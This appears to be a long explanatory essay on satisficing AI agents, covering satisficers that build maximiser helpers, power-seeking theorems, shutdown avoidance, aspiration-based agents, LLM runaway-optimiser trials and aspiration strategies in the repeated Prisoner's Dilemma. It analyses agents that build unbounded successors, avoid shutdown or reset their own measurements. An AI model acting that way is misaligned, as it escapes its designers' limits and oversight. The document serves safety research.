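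A preference for less effort can make a satisficer more likely to build a maximiser. Suppose a satisficer needs to raise u by 60. Doing the work alone takes 60 units of effort. Building a helper that raises u without end takes 5, and building one that stops at 60 takes 6, because the second helper needs a way to check its progress. All three plans are good enough, so a satisficer that prefers less effort builds the helper that never stops. The same preference kept the satisficer out of the contest between M(u) and M(-u) while u was above its threshold.

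The designer could make the satisficer count its helpers' effort as its own, so that building the endless helper would count as the most effort of the three plans. But the satisficer would need to predict what the helper will do and recognise which later activity it is responsible for, and a helper can build more helpers. The helper needn't even be a maximiser. Another commenter mentioned a self-copying paperclip machine that could be extremely dangerous without optimising anything.

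Some participants suggested limits on time and resources. Others objected that an agent under tight limits is less useful, and that an unfriendly agent would behave well until someone relaxed the limits. The reply was that limits at least contain the damage from a failed session. They do so only if they also cover the agent's helpers.

### What the other agents face

Once a satisficer becomes or builds a maximiser, other agents can no longer count on it being content with a range of outcomes. M(u) gains a full ally in place of a poor one, and M(-u) faces an enemy that resists every reduction in u.

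This changes the minimiser's best plan. In the previous section's example, u started at 80, the satisficer's threshold was 60, and it could restore 25 points. M(-u) could gain by cutting u so far that the satisficer gave up. Suppose the satisficer can also build a helper that restores 40. After a cut of 50, u stands at 30. The satisficer alone can raise it to 55, but the helper can raise it to 70, so building the helper is the only satisfactory option. M(-u) would have done better to cut 20 and leave u at 60. It now has to cut u by more than 60 to put the threshold out of reach.

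M(u) would prefer that the satisficer convert. It could make the rewrite easier by supplying a maximising program, or it could let u fall until the satisficer needs a stronger helper. An agent with an unrelated goal can also benefit. In the button example, a staple maximiser could offer to press the button if the satisficer turns itself into a second staple maximiser. The satisficer's rule permits it to accept, so the staple maximiser gains another staple maximiser in exchange for one paperclip. Armstrong's conditions for a harmless satisficer were meant to rule out gains of this size.

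### Seeking power without becoming a maximiser

A satisficer might cause similar trouble without rewriting itself or building anything. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proved that many kinds of agent, including satisficers, tend to keep their options open. In the paper, an agent seeks power when it moves to states from which it could do well, on average, at a wide range of goals, and the simplest example is staying alive.

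Turner and Tadepalli's satisficer has a finite menu of outcomes, or gambles over outcomes, and chooses with equal probability among those whose expected utility is at least t. In their Pac-Man example, a ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, and he can get either a cherry or an apple if he goes right. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to death, cherry and apple in six ways. Turner and Tadepalli work out the case t = 3, and the same rule gives the results for the other two thresholds below.

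| Utility of death | Assignments | Chance of survival, t = 0 | t = 3 | t = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Average | | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

With t = 3, two assignments favour survival, four are ties and none favours death. At t = 6 only the best outcome is good enough, so the satisficer behaves exactly like a maximiser. Lowering the threshold makes its behaviour less extreme for any one assignment, but the average probability of death over all six assignments stays at a third, because death is one of three outcomes.

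The general theorem compares a small set of outcomes A with a larger set B that contains n copies of A. Swapping the labels of some outcomes turns A into each copy, and the swaps must leave the whole menu unchanged. Of all the ways to reassign any utility function's values to the outcomes, those that make the satisficer more likely to choose from B are at least n times as numerous as those that make it more likely to choose from A. Turner and Tadepalli prove the same for maximisers, minimisers and every other agent whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of its options. They call such agents retargetable, because changing the utility function redirects them from one outcome to another.

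The theorem doesn't apply just because B has more options. Suppose that going right offered Pac-Man only two gambles, a 70% chance of the cherry and 30% of the apple, or the reverse. Suppose also that the utilities 10, 8 and 0 are assigned to death, the cherry and the apple in some order, and that the threshold is 7.5. Whenever death is worth 10 or 8, both gambles fall below the threshold, so the satisficer chooses death in four of the six possible assignments. The theorem doesn't cover this case because the gambles aren't copies of a guaranteed outcome.

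### Would it resist being switched off?

Suppose shutdown is one outcome and staying on gives access to 99 others. If all 100 are good enough, the satisficer in the theorem chooses shutdown 1% of the time. It rarely chooses shutdown because the other 99 outcomes all require it to stay on, even though it has no preference against being switched off.

This depends heavily on how the agent breaks ties. If it chose at random between "shut down" and "carry on", it would shut down half the time. If it took the easiest satisfactory option, and compliance was the easiest, it would always shut down. The theorem doesn't cover the second agent, because its choice depends on effort as well as expected utility. The result therefore applies to satisficers that pick a destination at random, which is an unusual way to satisfice and not how Simon's house seller chooses.

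Philosophers have also questioned what the counting shows. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) mainly criticises an earlier theorem about optimal agents by Turner and colleagues, but several of his objections apply here too. An agent acts on the goals it has, even if most rearrangements of those goals would favour different behaviour. The count matters only if designers might easily have produced one of the rearrangements, which needs a separate argument. Showing that an agent would avoid shutdown also doesn't show that it would take permanent control over humanity.

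Thorstad's best example replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If the satisficer above had 1,000 satisfactory dream states and 99 others, it would go to Dreamland about 91% of the time. If the theorem's defenders accept this, they have found an easy way to make the agent harmless. If they reply that a sensible agent would treat all the dream states as one, their argument now depends on what the agent values rather than on the number of outcomes. This is a good objection to any forecast based on the count alone, but it does not refute the mathematics.

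In a forum post with the same title as the paper *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner still finds the theorems informative about agents that choose by consequences, but calls the usual worries about utility maximisation "subtly misguided". He also thinks the earlier paper wrongly treated reward as what a trained agent tries to get, and that the later one makes the same mistake to a lesser degree. A commenter on the post showed that the relation "most assignments favour" can be circular, with a first option beating a second, the second a third, and the third the first, each by two to one. The relation therefore can't rank options in general, although the commenter suspected that the main results could be restated with one that can.

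In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds "an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for many goals. He doubts that the claim predicts much, because we often can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its final goals. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. A satisficer that could easily take over is therefore more worrying than one that would have to struggle to do so.

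### Do trained systems have such goals?

Both arguments assume an agent that evaluates the future by its expected utility, which leaves open whether training produces such agents. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that a highly capable system trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards some behaviour, may come to pursue internal goals that depend on the reward. They note that in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, one well-known learning algorithm never gets out of the first room, so no change of reward can redirect it to the others. Algorithms that explore better can be redirected, and Turner and Tadepalli expect this to become more common as training improves.

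A motivation in a trained system need not be a long-term goal. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses "motivation" for any learned pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to a particular result. That result might be as small as a closing bracket after an opening one in code. A system made up of such patterns may have no overall utility function u, in which case Armstrong's comparison between maximising and satisficing u doesn't apply.

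The forum question *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals?*, from February 2026, suggests three ways training might produce a goal with no stopping point. Developers might train a model on tasks that have no end, or reward it for a running total with no final reward and no penalty for time. Training might also find a model that pursues an endless goal internally and does well on a limited task only by coincidence, though the questioner thought this very unlikely. In a reply, Young said that the step from wanting more certainty to becoming a maximiser "isn't empirically grounded, so far", and that models trained to be helpful "stop just fine". This informal observation about ordinary use is little evidence of how a model would act if it could build a successor. Young agreed that maximising user engagement has no natural stopping point. A system that had really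 learned that goal would be a maximiser from the start and would not need to rewrite itself to become one.

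## Agents that keep a quantity within a band

A satisficer with only a floor can become a u-maximiser because no value of u is too high for it. Adding a ceiling usually rules this out. In *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong described a "doubly bounded satisficer", which keeps E(u) between a lower bound q and an upper bound r. Turning itself into a u-maximiser, M(u), would probably push E(u) above r, and turning itself into a u-minimiser, M(-u), would probably push it below q. These changes are acceptable only if the band includes the highest or lowest E(u) the agent can reach, respectively.

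Armstrong claimed only that this agent doesn't become a maximiser "directly", and it can still become one indirectly in several ways. In a world without chance, it can become a maximiser of a different function, which equals 1 when u is inside the band and 0 otherwise. It can also adopt an unrelated goal. In the button example from the previous section, where one paperclip gives u = 1, an agent with a band from 0.5 to 1.5 could turn itself into a staple maximiser that presses the button once.

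The band also applies to an average, so an agent can meet it with a lottery. Suppose M(u) would bring u to 100 and M(-u) would bring it to 0. An agent with a band of 45 to 55 could toss a fair coin to decide which of the two to become, because u would average 50. Jessica Taylor's lottery used averages in the same way.

### Choosing between two numbers

Armstrong illustrated the agent's behaviour with a small game. A random process draws two numbers, x and y, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent takes one, and u equals that number.

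| Policy | Expected u |
|---|---|
| Always take the lower number | 1/3 |
| Choose at random | 1/2 |
| Take the higher if both exceed 1/2, otherwise choose at random | 25/48 |
| Always take the higher number | 2/3 |

The third policy has three cases. Both numbers exceed 1/2 a quarter of the time, and the higher one is then 5/6 on average. Half the time one number is above 1/2 and the other below, and a random choice gives 1/2 on average. In the remaining quarter both are below 1/2, and a random choice gives 1/4. The total is

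¼ × 5/6 + ½ × ½ + ¼ × ¼ = 25/48.

Armstrong's post gives 19/48 because it has 1/3 in place of 5/6. That figure is too low. The policy does as well as random choice in two cases and better in the third, so its average must be above 1/2.

An agent with a very narrow band around 2/3 has to act almost exactly like M(u). If the band is around 1/2, the agent can do a good enough job by choosing at random, or by taking whichever number lies inside the band and choosing at random when neither or both do. But if it takes the higher number in those cases, its average rises to nearly 2/3, because both numbers usually miss a narrow band.

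The third policy works for a band around 25/48, and Armstrong noted that no natural utility function would lead a maximiser to adopt it. Other policies also work, such as acting as a maximiser with probability 9/16 and as a minimiser with probability 7/16, since 9/16 × 2/3 + 7/16 × 1/3 is also 25/48. So even a very narrow band may not determine whether the agent will be moderate or extreme on a given occasion.

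The band also doesn't keep u itself near the target. With a band from 0.49 to 0.51, an agent that chooses at random ends up with a number inside the band only 2% of the time. Even an agent that takes such a number whenever it can would end up with one only about 4% of the time.

### When the agent would rather not know

Now suppose the agent recalculates expected utility after seeing the two numbers, with the same band from 0.49 to 0.51. If they are 0.2 and 0.9, it can take the 0.9 with probability 3/7 and the 0.2 otherwise, which gives an expected utility of 0.5. If they are 0.8 and 0.9, every mixture gives an expected utility above the band. The two numbers fall on the same side of 1/2 half the time, so an agent that looks at them ends up outside its band in nearly half of cases. If it chooses without looking, its expected utility is exactly 1/2.

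As Armstrong pointed out, information can't hurt an agent that can first modify itself to ignore it. Without that ability, an agent may prefer not to have the information, depending partly on how it breaks ties.

The problem is clearer if the acceptable values have a gap in the middle. Suppose the agent accepts an expected utility of at most 0.4 or at least 0.6. It is about to see a coin toss, and knows that it will choose an option worth 0.3 after heads and one worth 0.7 after tails. Each choice will be acceptable when the agent makes it, but the agent's expected utility before the toss is 0.5, which is unacceptable. If the agent never sees the coin, it can choose one of the two options and keep its expected utility acceptable.

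Other agents can exploit this. If someone tells the agent that the numbers are 0.8 and 0.9, nothing in the world has changed, but the agent now has a reason to look for another way to lower u.

### Resistance in both directions

A satisficer with a single threshold resists only the minimiser, but one that keeps a quantity u within a band resists the maximiser just as firmly. Suppose the band is 45 to 55, u starts at 50, and the band agent can move u by up to 20 points in either direction. If the maximiser or minimiser pushes u outside the band, the agent moves it back only to the nearest edge, because it prefers less effort.

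| Move by the other agent | u after the move | Response of the band agent | Final u |
|---|---|---|---|
| M(u) adds 5 | 55 | none | 55 |
| M(u) adds 20 | 70 | lowers u by 15 | 55 |
| M(-u) takes away 20 | 30 | raises u by 15 | 45 |
| M(u) adds 30 | 80 | cannot reach 55 | 60 to 80 |

If M(u) and M(-u) are both active, the band agent helps whichever is weaker. When M(u) adds 40 and M(-u) subtracts 20, u stands at 70 and the band agent subtracts another 15. If M(-u) had been stronger by the same margin, the band agent would have helped M(u) instead. As long as the band agent can offset the excess, neither opponent gains anything by pushing u past the edge of the band.

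M(u) can still gain a little by waiting, but no more than the width of the band. Suppose u is 30 and M(u) has 15 points to add. If M(u) acts first, u reaches 45 and the band agent does nothing. If M(u) waits, the band agent raises u to 45, and M(u) can then raise it to 55, a gain of ten points, which is the full width of the band. A narrower band would reduce the possible gain, but the band agent would have to intervene more often.

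Whether resistance to M(u) is desirable depends on what u measures. A room can be too hot as well as too cold, so a heating system should work against someone who keeps raising the temperature. But an agent that keeps the number of paperclips in the world near nine would have to destroy other people's paperclips. Its designer could avoid this by counting only the paperclips that the agent makes. Other agents' production would then not affect the count, so the agent would have no reason to interfere with it.

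Two satisficers with floors of 45 and 60 for the same quantity u don't conflict, since both accept any value of 60 or more. Two agents that keep u within bands do conflict if their bands don't overlap. If A wants u between 45 and 55 and B wants it between 60 and 70, A lowers u to 55, B raises it to 60, and so on for as long as both have the means. A compromise at 57 or 58 satisfies neither. If the bands overlapped, say from 50 to 55, any value in the overlap would end the conflict.

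One exception arises because the bands apply to expected utility, and A and B may disagree about the chance of some event. They could agree to set u at 70 if the event happens and 50 if it doesn't. If A thinks the chance is 20% and B thinks it is 70%, A expects 54 and B expects 64, so both are content until they learn whether the event happened.

### Passing a target from step to step

Armstrong sketched an agent but gave no method for choosing its actions. Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and several colleagues have since developed one. Their agents have "aspirations", which are sets of acceptable expected values that can have an upper limit as well as a lower one. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) prove that such an agent meets its aspiration whenever this is possible,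 provided that the environment is finite and never returns to an earlier state, and that the agent has a correct model of it.

The agent first works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could reach from each state and after each possible action. It then chooses an action and passes the remaining target on to the next state. For example, an agent might water a garden on two days, pouring 0, 4 or 8 litres each day, and aim for an expected total of 10 litres.

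- If it pours 8 litres on the first day, it needs 2 more on average, so on the second day it pours 0 or 4 with equal chances.
- If it pours 4 litres, it needs 6 more, and later pours 4 or 8 with equal chances.
- If it pours nothing, it can reach at most 8. It can keep this option only as part of a random mixture with a plan that overshoots, such as pouring 8 and then 4.

Each plan has an expected total of 10, but the actual total is always 8 or 12. When the target is a band, the agent shifts the band to fit what is reachable after the action and narrows it if necessary.

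The agent needs a further rule to handle chance events. Suppose it pours 4 litres on the first day, and there is an even chance that overnight rain will add another 6. On the second day it can add between 0 and 8 litres, so the expected total can be anything from 7 to 15, and the target of 10 is three eighths of the way up that range. The standard rule of Dima and colleagues keeps the target three eighths of the way up the range in every state that might follow. The agent therefore aims to add 3 litres on average on the second day, whether or not it has rained. The garden gets 13 litres on average after rain and 7 after a dry night, which makes 10 overall.

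A gardener who looked outside would add nothing after rain and 6 litres after a dry night, and reach 10 on average either way. The general version of the method permits this, because those two targets also average 3. The standard rule doesn't do this, which makes a large difference to other agents. If M(u) supplies the water instead of the rain, an agent following the standard rule allows for M(u)'s possible interference in advance, then leaves the result alone. The band agent that pushed u back from 70 to 55, by contrast, was responding to what had happened.

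Dima and colleagues model everything outside the agent as an environment with fixed probabilities, so they don't cover an opponent that adapts. If the agent's model gives M(u) a probability of one half of adding the water, but M(u) always adds it, the average rises to 13 and the guarantee fails because the model is wrong.

The method also handles several quantities at once. One example is an instruction to buy a total of ten apples and oranges for at most €1 each. The acceptable combinations form a region instead of a band, and the agent never has to weigh the quantities against each other in a single utility function. To simplify the calculations, the agent uses a simpler shape inside the set of expected results it can reach. For two quantities, this shape is a triangle whose corners are the expected results of three reference policies.

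An agent whose aspiration has a floor but no effective ceiling starts out as an ordinary satisficer. Its target can shrink along the way, so it may later aim for less than the highest value available and avoid maximisation in more situations than a satisficer would. The targets can also be probabilities, such as at least a 95% chance of a good event and at most a 1% chance of a bad one. An agent with these targets doesn't need to pursue certainty, unlike the agent with the two-valued utility function V.

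### Choosing a safe way to meet the target

Many policies usually meet the same target, including some that swing violently between extremes. Dima and colleagues use this freedom to add safety criteria. One penalises departures from a default policy, which might come from watching people do similar tasks. Another, which they call disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future from a given state if it tried to, or if it malfunctioned.

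They measure this by the Shannon entropy of the most unpredictable future that the agent could bring about. If a state lets the agent choose freely among n endings, and each choice leads straight to its ending, the entropy is log n. The agent then scores each action and chooses at random, giving lower scores a higher probability:

probability of an action ∝ exp(-β × penalty).

With disordering potential as the only penalty and β = 1, an action that leads to n endings gets a weight of exp(-log n) = 1/n. In the earlier result, Turner and Tadepalli's satisficer stayed on 99% of the time because 99 of its 100 satisfactory outcomes required staying on. With this penalty, "shut down" gets a weight of 1 and "stay on" gets 1/99, so the agent would instead shut down 99% of the time. But if the agent can meet its target only by staying on, the penalty can't make it shut down.

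Dima and colleagues advise against strictly minimising any of these penalties, since that would reintroduce optimisation. They argue that a random choice among adequate actions is "very unlikely to be special in a harmful way". This is plausible when harmful actions are rare among the adequate ones. It is less reassuring if an opponent has left the agent only a few ways to reach its target, most of them drastic.

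### Can trained systems hold a band?

The aspiration-based agent calculates its policy explicitly. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, would instead keep to a band when told to. In one task, the model had to keep a bodily level near a target by deciding at each step how much to eat. Eating raised the level, random changes pushed it up or down, and the model lost no reward for small deviations. If the level was too high, the model could only eat nothing and wait. Each model had ten trials of 100 steps in each task and could see the full history of the trial.

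Both models mostly succeeded when they had one level to control, but often failed after a good start when they had two independent levels, each with a target of 100. In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to target for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second, which ended 227 above target. In another trial, the failure was much larger.

| Step | Amount consumed for the second level | Distance above target |
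|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 3 |
| 31 | 15 | 309 |
| 35 | 35 | 418 |
| 45 | 80 | 955 |
| 99 | 325 | 10,984 |

The amounts in the table suggest something less purposeful than the runaway maximisation to which Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare such failures. The prompt stated that resources were unlimited, so a real maximiser could have consumed a million units at once. GPT-4o mini instead mostly increased its request by 5 at a time, as if continuing a number series. The explanations that Pihlakas and Kuriakose propose include imitation of its own earlier answers, a learned tendency to maximise, and difficulty in tracking two goals, but they do not claim to have identified the mechanism.

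For anyone dealing with such a system, when it fails may matter more than why. An observer who watched the first 40 steps would have expected it to keep both quantities within their bands, but by the end it was maximising one of them, as M(u) would. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that the models usually did not recover once they had gone wrong. The published trials are selected examples without overall failure rates, and both models are small ones from 2024, so they are weak evidence about newer systems. The trials also included only random disturbances. Pihlakas has separately built simulated worlds in which several agents with such goals share resources, which would test the conflicts described above more directly.

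A trained agent may also stop regulating the quantity if it can change its own measurement of it. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained small agents to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The agents received one reward for finishing and another for relieving three internal "needs": to explore, to pick things up and to open doors. The total reward from the needs could never exceed 0.75, while the reward for finishing quickly was more than 0.9. Some agents also had an action that reset all the needs to zero.

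Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. On every layout Metoyer checked, some way of solving the task earned more reward than any way of failing it, so the limited reward didn't make giving up the best policy. The standard learning algorithm rarely found such a solution, and the agents' behaviour generally stayed close to random. An M(u) that cannot overpower a band agent might therefore try giving it an easy way to adjust its own readings. In Metoyer's door task, a penalty of 0.1 for each reset restored learning in every run, but with a penalty of 0.01 only 3 of 20 runs succeeded.

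## A fixed aspiration in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

So far, the other agents have tried to raise or lower a quantity that the satisficer also cared about. A selfish maximiser in the Prisoner's Dilemma cares only about its own payoff. When it plays a satisficer repeatedly, however, the satisficer's reaction to one round affects what the maximiser can earn in the next. The aspiration level α can therefore either protect the satisficer or expose it to exploitation. The payoffs are again T = 5, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0.

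### Five kinds of satisficer

Tanabe and Masuda (2011), in *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels*, start with a player that repeats its action if its last payoff reached its aspiration level, α, and switches to the other action if it didn't. The player doesn't predict its partner's action or consider its partner's payoff.

Each round has only four possible payoffs, so only α's position among them matters. For example, a player with an aspiration of 2.1 behaves exactly like one with an aspiration of 3.9.

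| Aspiration α | Satisfactory payoffs | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | all | never switches |
| Above 0, up to 2 | 2, 4, 5 | switches only after cooperating with a defector |
| Above 2, up to 4 | 4, 5 | switches whenever the other player defects |
| Above 4, up to 5 | 5 | switches unless it has just defected on a cooperator |
| Above 5 | none | switches every round |

An aspiration between P and R produces the strategy called win-stay, lose-shift, or Pavlov. A player with an aspiration between S and P cooperates until its partner defects, then defects in every later round, because defecting always gives it a payoff of at least 2. Game theorists call this strategy Grim.

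### What a patient maximiser does

The best replies below follow from the switching rule and are not results from the paper. The satisficer starts by cooperating, neither player makes mistakes, and the game has no known last round. The maximiser knows α and values a payoff one round later at δ times the same payoff now, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1. A patient maximiser has δ close to 1.

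If α is 0 or less, the satisficer cooperates whatever happens. The maximiser defects in every round and gets 5, while the satisficer gets 0, which meets its aspiration.

If α is between 0 and 2, one defection earns the maximiser 5, but the satisficer then defects forever and the maximiser gets 2 in each later round. Cooperating throughout is at least as good if

4/(1 - δ) ≥ 5 + 2δ/(1 - δ),

which holds when δ is at least 1/3. In general the requirement is δ ≥ (T - R)/(T - P).

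With α between 2 and 4, a defection still earns 5 and makes the satisficer defect in the next round. The maximiser should then defect as well. Cooperating would earn it 0, and the satisficer would get 5 and carry on defecting. Mutual defection gives the satisficer only 2, so it returns to cooperation and the maximiser can defect on it again. This cycle pays the maximiser 5, 2, 5, 2 and so on, an average of 3.5, when steady cooperation would pay 4. A patient maximiser therefore cooperates. The comparison over two rounds is

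4 + 4δ ≥ 5 + 2δ,

so δ must be at least 1/2. For other payoffs the condition is δ ≥ (T - R)/(R - P), which a sufficiently patient player can meet only if R is greater than (T + P)/2. If the two are equal, a maximiser that cares only about its long-run average is indifferent.

A satisficer with α between 4 and 5 defects after every round in which it cooperated, even if its partner cooperated too. Cooperating with it doesn't make it more likely to cooperate later, so the maximiser always defects, and the satisficer alternates between the two actions. The same happens with α above 5.

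| Aspiration α | Patient maximiser | Satisficer's average | Maximiser's average | Satisficer's average against constant defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | always defects | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Above 0, up to 2 | cooperates | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Above 2, up to 4 | cooperates | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Above 4 | always defects | 1 | 3.5 | 1 |

An aspiration can fail by being too low or too high. The satisficer with the lowest aspiration never punishes defection. Those with the highest aspirations punish cooperation as well as defection, so the maximiser has no reason to cooperate. The maximiser also gets only 3.5 against them, compared with 4 against a satisficer with a more modest aspiration.

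Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, reached the same two thresholds for δ in a different way. They considered two players who take turns learning the best strategy against each other and choose their actions based only on the previous round. Only three of the 16 such strategies without randomness can be the best reply to themselves over a range of discount factors: always defecting, Grim, and win-stay, lose-shift. The strategies of the other three aspiration ranges are generally not the best reply to themselves.

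These satisficers remember only one round, so a maximiser gains no advantage over them by remembering more. This follows from a theorem of Press and Dyson, which *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (2019) uses.

The result for win-stay, lose-shift depends heavily on the payoffs. In the common version with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, R equals (T + P)/2, so any maximiser that discounts the future at all does better by defecting against win-stay, lose-shift in every round than by cooperating. Grim still secures cooperation in that game if δ is at least 1/2.

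### If the maximiser doesn't know the aspiration

A partner that cooperates can't tell the first three kinds of satisficer apart, because they all get 4 and keep cooperating. The other two reveal themselves by defecting in the second round. A maximiser could defect once to find out which of the first three it is facing.

If α is 0 or less, the maximiser learns from the test that it can exploit its partner forever, gaining 1 in each round. If α is between 0 and 2, the test ends cooperation, and the maximiser loses 2 in each later round. If α is between 2 and 4, the partner plays win-stay, lose-shift, so the maximiser gets 5 and then 2 instead of 4 and 4, and cooperation can then resume. A very patient maximiser should therefore try the test if it thinks the first range is more than twice as likely as the second. The probability of the third range hardly matters, because the total loss there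 is only 1.

A satisficer that would put up with anything therefore benefits from being mistaken for one that never forgives.

In *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Kim, Choi and Baek (2021) examined a game in which a player who cooperates loses c and its partner gains 1. A newcomer watches a population in which everyone uses the same strategy, then chooses the best reply to what it believes that strategy to be. If the strategy is win-stay, lose-shift and the newcomer can identify it with certainty, its best reply is to play the same strategy, as long as c is below 1/2.

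If the newcomer has seen too few mistakes, it can't tell whether the others are win-stay, lose-shift players, unconditional cooperators, or players of a third strategy. If it considers all three equally likely, win-stay, lose-shift is its best choice only when c is below 2/9. When c is higher, its best choice is the strategy of a satisficer whose aspiration is between R and T, which exploits unconditional cooperators. So the protection an aspiration provides depends partly on others having seen what happens when someone defects.

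### An opponent that always defects

A selfish maximiser cooperates with win-stay, lose-shift because that earns it an average of 4 per round, rather than the 3.5 it would get by always defecting. An opponent that accepts 3.5 and always defects reduces win-stay, lose-shift's average to 1. Win-stay, lose-shift gets 0 when it cooperates and 2 when it defects, and because it finds both unsatisfactory, it alternates between the two. Masuda and Nakamura (2011), in *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level*, also note that unconditional defectors exploit win-stay, lose-shift.

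The satisficer with an aspiration between 0 and 2 does much better. It loses the first round, then defects and gets 2 in every later round, which is the most anyone can get against a constant defector.

A player that only wanted to minimise the satisficer's payoff would also choose constant defection against all five kinds of satisficer. If u is the satisficer's own payoff, the last column of the table shows the payoff that M(-u) can force on it.

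If M(u) has a discount factor above 4/5, its best strategy against a satisficer with an aspiration between 0 and 4 is to defect once, which makes the satisficer defect, and then cooperate forever. The satisficer gets 0 in the first round and 5 in every later one, which is better than a steady 4. It keeps defecting because 5 meets its aspiration. An observer who saw only the first round would think M(u) was trying to harm the satisficer.

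### Openings and mistakes

So far, an aspiration between 0 and 2 looks at least as good as one between 2 and 4. Both secure a payoff of 4 with a patient maximiser, but the lower aspiration also works with a less patient one and gives more protection from a constant defector. The higher aspiration produces win-stay, lose-shift, which can recover after something goes wrong.

Suppose the satisficer starts by defecting. If its aspiration is 2 or less, either payoff from defection (2 or 5) satisfies it, so it keeps defecting. The maximiser defects as well, and both get 2 forever. Win-stay, lose-shift gets 2 in the first round and switches to cooperation, and both players cooperate from then on if the maximiser's δ is at least 1/2. With an aspiration above 4, the satisficer still averages 1 against the maximiser's 3.5.

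Mistakes have a similar effect. Suppose two win-stay, lose-shift players are cooperating and one defects by accident.

1. The one who defected gets 5 and will defect again. The other gets 0 and will switch to defection.
2. Both defect and get 2, so both switch.
3. Both cooperate.

A maximiser that knows its partner plays win-stay, lose-shift does best to follow the same steps.

If the satisficer has an aspiration between 0 and 2, a single accidental defection by either player ends cooperation. The maximiser could keep cooperating until the satisficer cooperates by accident, gets 4, and keeps cooperating. But since only a mistake by the satisficer restores cooperation, both players would cooperate only a third of the time if mistakes are rare and equally likely for each player. The maximiser would then average ⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 0, or about 1.33. It gets 2 by defecting instead, so in the long run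 both players defect and get 2.

In general, this kind of patience is worthwhile only if R + 2S > 3P. In the game Kim and colleagues used, this condition holds when the cost c is below 1/3, and they found that unconditional cooperation is then the best reply to Grim.

The satisficer with an aspiration of 0 or less benefits from mistakes. After it defects by accident, the payoff meets its aspiration, so it keeps defecting until its next mistake. It spends half its time on each action, so a maximiser that always defects averages 3.5 and the satisficer averages 1 instead of 0.

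These conclusions assume that both players move at the same time. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* compares this with a game in which they take turns, and finds that once players can make mistakes, every stable cooperative strategy in the alternating game requires some randomness. A satisficer that switches strictly according to its threshold does not randomise.

### Satisficers playing each other

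Tanabe and Masuda also give formulas for the average payoff when any two of the five kinds play each other over a very long game with rare mistakes. The table below shows the results for the payoffs used here. Each row is a player's own aspiration, and each column is its opponent's.

| Own aspiration | 0 or less | 0 to 2 | 2 to 4 | 4 to 5 | Above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | 2.75 | 1.67 | 2.75 | 1.75 | 2.75 |
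| 0 to 2 | 3.33 | 2 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 to 4 | 2.75 | 1.6 | 4 | 2 | 2.75 |
| 4 to 5 | 3 | 1 | 3.67 | 3 | 3 |
| Above 5 | 2.75 | 1 | 2.75 | 3 | 2.75 |

Two win-stay, lose-shift players get 4 each, and no other pairing leads to lasting cooperation. But against every other opponent, the best of the five aspirations is the one between 0 and 2. So win-stay, lose-shift is worth choosing only if enough others choose it. If a population contains only win-stay, lose-shift players and players with an aspiration between 0 and 2, and everyone plays everyone, the win-stay, lose-shift players earn more only when they make up over half the population.

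A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Tanabe and Masuda report that, among the five strategies, win-stay, lose-shift against itself is a Nash equilibrium, and that an aspiration between S and P is also one when 3P is greater than R + 2S, as it is here (6 against 4). An aspiration between R and T is not an equilibrium, but win-stay, lose-shift can't invade a population of players who have it, because a win-stay, lose-shift newcomer would get 2 against them while they get 3 from each other.

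The first of these claims needs a condition that they leave out. By their own formula, a player with an aspiration between S and P gets (R + 2T + 2P)/5 against win-stay, lose-shift, which is more than R whenever R is below (T + P)/2. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, for example, it gets 3.4 instead of 3. The payoffs in their simulations avoid the problem. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (2012) states the condition and proves that when it holds, win-stay, lose-shift has a large basin of attraction, meaning that a wide range of starting populations will evolve towards it.

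*Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* finds that only three of the 16 strategies that look back one round cooperate fully with their own kind when mistakes are rare. It also finds that, of those three, only win-stay, lose-shift can be an equilibrium, and only if the benefit of cooperation is at least twice its cost.

### Can aspirations evolve into the right range?

A population of players with low aspirations won't necessarily arrive at win-stay, lose-shift. Tanabe and Masuda calculated which small changes in aspiration would benefit a player when nearly everyone has the same fixed aspiration. Starting from 0, the average aspiration should rise to about 2. It should stop there because a lone player with an aspiration just above 2 gets 1.6 from neighbours who get 2 from each other, as the table shows.

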